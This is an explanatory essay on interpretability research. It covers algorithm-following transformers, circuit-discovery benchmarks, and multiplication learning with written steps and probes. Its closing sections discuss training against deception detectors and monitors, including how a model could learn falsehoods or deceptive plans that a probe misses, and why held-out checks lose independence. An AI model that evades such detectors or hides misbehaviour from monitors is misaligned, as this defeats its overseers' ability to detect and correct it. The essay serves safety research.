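Most of their algorithms came from programs for Tracr (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023), a compiler that turns a short program directly into the weights of a transformer, with no training. For example, one program computes the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. Tracr compiles it into an MLP layer that marks each x with a 1 and every other token with a 0, followed by an attention layer that averages the marks. Each variable has its own directions in the activations, which nothing else uses. The mechanism is therefore known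 exactly, but the network looks unlike a trained one, with most of its weights at zero.

Gupta and colleagues trained 85 transformers to follow programs of this kind, plus one to follow a simplified version of the GPT-2 circuit. The tasks included removing repeated tokens and checking whether a word's length is odd or even. They assigned each step of a program to a whole attention head or MLP layer. They trained the 16 main models until every swap in the validation set gave the right result. Spare components often affected the output in models trained without the strict penalty, but had almost no effect in models trained with it.

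The researchers also ran tests that were not part of the training. Replacing any one spare component with its average activations changed at most 9% of the answers, and usually none. Replacing all of them at once was more damaging. Accuracy then ranged from 63% to 100% on the 14 classification tasks, and was 0% and 53% on the two tasks with numerical answers. A numerical answer counted as wrong if it was off by 0.05 or more. Allowing errors of up to 0.25 raised the 0% to 84%.

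Changing so many components at once can push any network into unfamiliar states, which may explain much of this. But training had swapped only one spare component at a time, so it could not penalise components that back each other up. To discourage this, Gupta and colleagues swapped about half of the spare components at once when training most of the later models.

### How well searches recover a known algorithm

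With these networks, researchers can compare the circuit that a search finds with the correct one. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for such searches, describes the main types. ACDC (automatic circuit discovery) starts with all the connections between components and removes each one whose removal hardly affects performance. This requires a separate run of the model for every connection. Edge attribution patching, a baseline in the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, is much cheaper. It estimates all the effects from gradients:

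$$\text{effect of } u\to v \;\approx\; (x'_u-x_u)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial x_v},$$

where $x_u$ and $x'_u$ are component $u$'s outputs on the original problem and an altered one, $x_v$ is the input to component $v$, and $m$ is the model's performance. Because this estimate assumes that performance changes at a steady rate, a variant with "integrated gradients" averages the gradient over several points between the two activations. A fourth method, subnetwork probing, learns which components or connections it can switch off.

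Gupta and colleagues scored each method by how reliably it ranked connections in the true circuit above other connections. ACDC did best overall, although its lead over integrated gradients was not statistically significant. A randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen score from plain attribution patching about 91% of the time, from subnetwork probing on components 74%, from integrated gradients 56%, and from subnetwork probing on connections 54%. But on the task of checking whether a word's length is odd or even, every method except plain attribution patching beat ACDC.

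ACDC usually scored at least as well on the compiled Tracr networks as on the trained ones, so tests on compiled networks alone would make it look more reliable than it is. The trained networks are closer to ordinary ones in their weight distribution and in how their accuracy changes as ACDC removes parts. However, their gradients were very small, possibly because training had continued until every swap succeeded. Small gradients would handicap plain attribution patching in particular, so the ranking of methods may not carry over to language models.

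A method that scores perfectly on this benchmark has found the right connections, but it would still have to determine what passes along them, such as whether a head supplies a carry or a digit. The networks are also very small, and each does a single task.

### Multiplication with the steps removed

Training on swaps requires trainers to choose a place in the network for every variable. Training on written steps or extra prediction targets requires less of them, and both have worked on multiplication. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained two-layer transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers and write the product from the units digit up. When they trained on answers alone, the network got about 81% of the individual digits right but less than 1% of the products. It learned the two lowest digits and the highest one quickly, then the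 third-lowest, but never the four in between. A 12-layer network got stuck in the same way.

The middle digits are hard because each depends on many pairs of digits. If $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the digits of the two numbers, counting from the right, and $r_k$ is the carry out of column $k$, then

$$\hat c_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + r_{k-1},\qquad c_k = \hat c_k \bmod 10,\qquad r_k=\lfloor \hat c_k/10\rfloor .$$

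The running sum $\hat c_k$ determines both the digit to write, $c_k$, and the carry to pass on. For 12 × 34, the units give 2 × 4 = 8. The tens give 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, so the network should write 0 and carry 1. The hundreds give 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, and the answer is 408.

One successful network first trained on multiplication problems with the working written out. For 12 × 34, the working gives 12 × 4 = 48, then 12 × 30 = 360, then the total, 408. After each pass through the training data, the researchers removed eight more tokens from the start of the working, until only the problem and answer remained. The network then solved all 1,000 test problems without writing any steps.

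Bai and colleagues found that changing a digit in the problem affected the later answer digits it should affect in this network, but not in the failed one. A probe could also read the running sums much more accurately from this network. The attention patterns suggested that the first layer combines pairs of digits and stores the results at earlier positions, and that the second layer collects the pairs needed for the next digit of the answer.

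These tests support the conclusion that the network learned to combine the right digits, but none of them changes a running sum inside the network to see whether the answer changes accordingly. The attention patterns also suggest that the network did not simply learn the written method, which multiplies the whole first number by one digit of the second at a time. Instead, it seems to collect single-digit products separately for each digit of the answer. If so, the written steps helped the network learn a working method but did not determine which method it learned.

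Another network never saw any working. Bai and colleagues instead attached a linear predictor to each of two attention heads in the second layer and penalised errors in the running sums:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{answer}}+\lambda\,\frac{1}{2}\sum_{h=1}^{2}\frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=0}^{7}\big(z_k^h-\hat c_k\big)^2,$$

where $z_k^h$ is the prediction from head $h$ just before the network writes digit $k$. This network reached 99% accuracy. The improvement from under 1% is good evidence that the extra target helped it learn, but nothing in the loss requires the network to use the running sum once a predictor can read it. The probes in Geiger and colleagues' image task had a similar target and did not help at all.

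The second network's attention formed a similar pattern of pairs, but it also had a head that attended to all the necessary digits at once. The two training methods therefore seem to have produced related but not identical mechanisms.

### Teaching a left-to-right method

*Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* keeps the written steps. To add 157 + 248, the GASING method works from left to right. It starts with 1 + 2 = 3, then appends 5 + 4 = 9 to make 39. The units total 15, so it adds 1 to the 9 and appends a 5. The 9 becomes 10, so it carries 1 to the 3, and the result is 405.

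The researchers wrote programs for all four arithmetic operations and turned each program's steps into Indonesian text. They trained an 86-million-weight transformer from scratch on 90,000 of these solutions, using numbers of up to three digits. It got over 80% of 10,000 new problems right. They compared it with larger language models but not with the same network trained on a right-to-left method, so the result does not show that GASING itself improved accuracy.

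They did test whether the model used its written steps as the procedure intends. When the model was writing a step, they blocked its attention either to an earlier step that this one needs or to one that it does not. The difference in the resulting loss,

$$\Gamma=\Delta_{\text{needed}}-\Delta_{\text{not needed}},$$

was positive even before accuracy rose sharply. At that point the model was already connecting the steps in the right order but making many mistakes in small calculations within them. As it made fewer of these mistakes, its accuracy rose from below 10% to about 60%.

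This is evidence about whether the model uses the steps internally, and it shows that a model can learn the structure of a procedure before it can execute it reliably. But blocking a step removes everything in it, so a more specific test would be to change only a carry and check that the correct digits change.

The evidence for the paper's other claim, that the model later develops a kind of "mental arithmetic", is weaker. Probes and direct readings of the last layers found the correct digit more clearly as training went on. But the researchers took these readings just before the model wrote the digit, when any model about to write the correct digit must already contain it, so the readings cannot show whether the model recalled the digit or calculated it.

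### When the check becomes the training target

Being able to read the running sum from an ordinary network with a probe is weak evidence about how the network multiplies, and it is almost no evidence if researchers trained the network to make the probe succeed. Circuit distillation has the same problem when researchers judge it by the similarity score they used in training.

Swap training is less vulnerable because it directly targets the causal relationship. If swaps also succeed on new problems, the answer responds to the reserved activations as the algorithm predicts. But the network may add differently when no activations are swapped. It might find 405 by heuristics, compare the reserved carry with the digits, and adjust its answer only if they disagree. Such a network would pass every carry swap even though the carry made no difference in ordinary sums. The strict penalty makes this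 harder, because swapping the components that run the heuristics would change the answer.

Safety researchers argue about a higher-stakes version of this problem, in which people use internal measurements to detect deception or other misbehaviour. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Steven Byrnes, 2026) quotes two critics of training on such measurements. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that training against a detector of bad thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that are harder to detect. Zvi Mowshowitz called this kind of training "The Most Forbidden Technique" in 2025, because developers lose the measurement where they most need it. Training against a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning can similarly make the monitor less informative.

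Goodfire, a company that develops tools for understanding neural networks, makes the opposing case in *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026). It argues that training on outputs alone gives developers too little control over what a model learns. For example, training on many texts that do basic maths in the style of a pirate improves the model's maths but also teaches it to talk like a pirate. Goodfire wants to break each update into parts that people can recognise, then keep the maths and discard the pirate style. It concedes that deleting the pirate direction from the update fails, because the model learns to represent the same thing another way.

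Its answer to the worry about probes comes from work on reducing false statements. A probe rewards the model during training but reads the activations of a frozen copy of the model, so the model being trained cannot raise its reward by rearranging its activations. Goodfire reports that this worked over billions of tokens of training, and that the probe could still detect false statements in the trained model.

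That is a counterexample to the idea that training on a probe must ruin it. But because the probe reads only the frozen copy, the reward depends on what the model writes, not on how the model came to write it. This makes a frozen probe hard to fool, but also a poor tool for teaching a mechanism.

Byrnes agrees with the critics about ordinary language models. His defence applies to a different design, based on the human brain, in which beliefs and desires are separate and learned in different ways. People feel bad when they believe that a distant friend is suffering, so something in the brain must detect that belief and turn it into a reward signal. The signal changes what people want without directly changing what they believe, so learning does not directly push beliefs into a form that the brain would fail to detect.

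He later added the caveat that if such a system happened to try a deceptive plan that the detector missed, the reward would make it repeat that plan. Goodfire's frozen copy has the same problem, because a model could happen to make false statements that the probe misses and then produce more of them. Both designs stop training from directly reshaping the activations that the detector reads, but training can still reward deception or falsehoods that the detector misses.

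Swap training has no such separation, since its gradients pass through the activations it measures. The danger is probably smaller in arithmetic, because column addition satisfies both the loss on answers and the loss on swaps. A model is more likely to evade a detector when the behaviour the detector penalises is rewarded elsewhere. For example, a confident false statement might be rewarded if people prefer confident answers.

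### Keeping some checks out of training

Goodfire suggests using one set of tools to train a model and another to test it. The training tools have to use little compute because they run constantly. The testing tools can be slow and thorough, since developers might need them only once before release. Goodfire describes this as a hypothetical solution that would need extensive testing.

In arithmetic, trainers could hold back several kinds of test from training. They could leave every sum with a 7 in the units column out of the swaps, then see whether the carry still works on them. They could also train on changes to the final answer, then check whether removing the first carry removes the second. Or they could hold back a whole method, such as ablation. When Gupta and colleagues replaced all the spare components with averages, they found weaknesses in networks that had passed every swap used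 in training.

Held-out checks are only a partial remedy because different tools can miss the same things. Goodfire points out that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how networks represent information. If a student stored a second carry in a form that linear methods cannot isolate, a linear probe and a swap based on rotation could both miss it.

A held-out check also becomes less independent each time trainers act on its results. If they train ten versions of a network and release the only one that passes the ablation test, they have selected the network for passing that test, even though they never used the test to compute gradients. They would need a new test to find out whether the network passed by luck.
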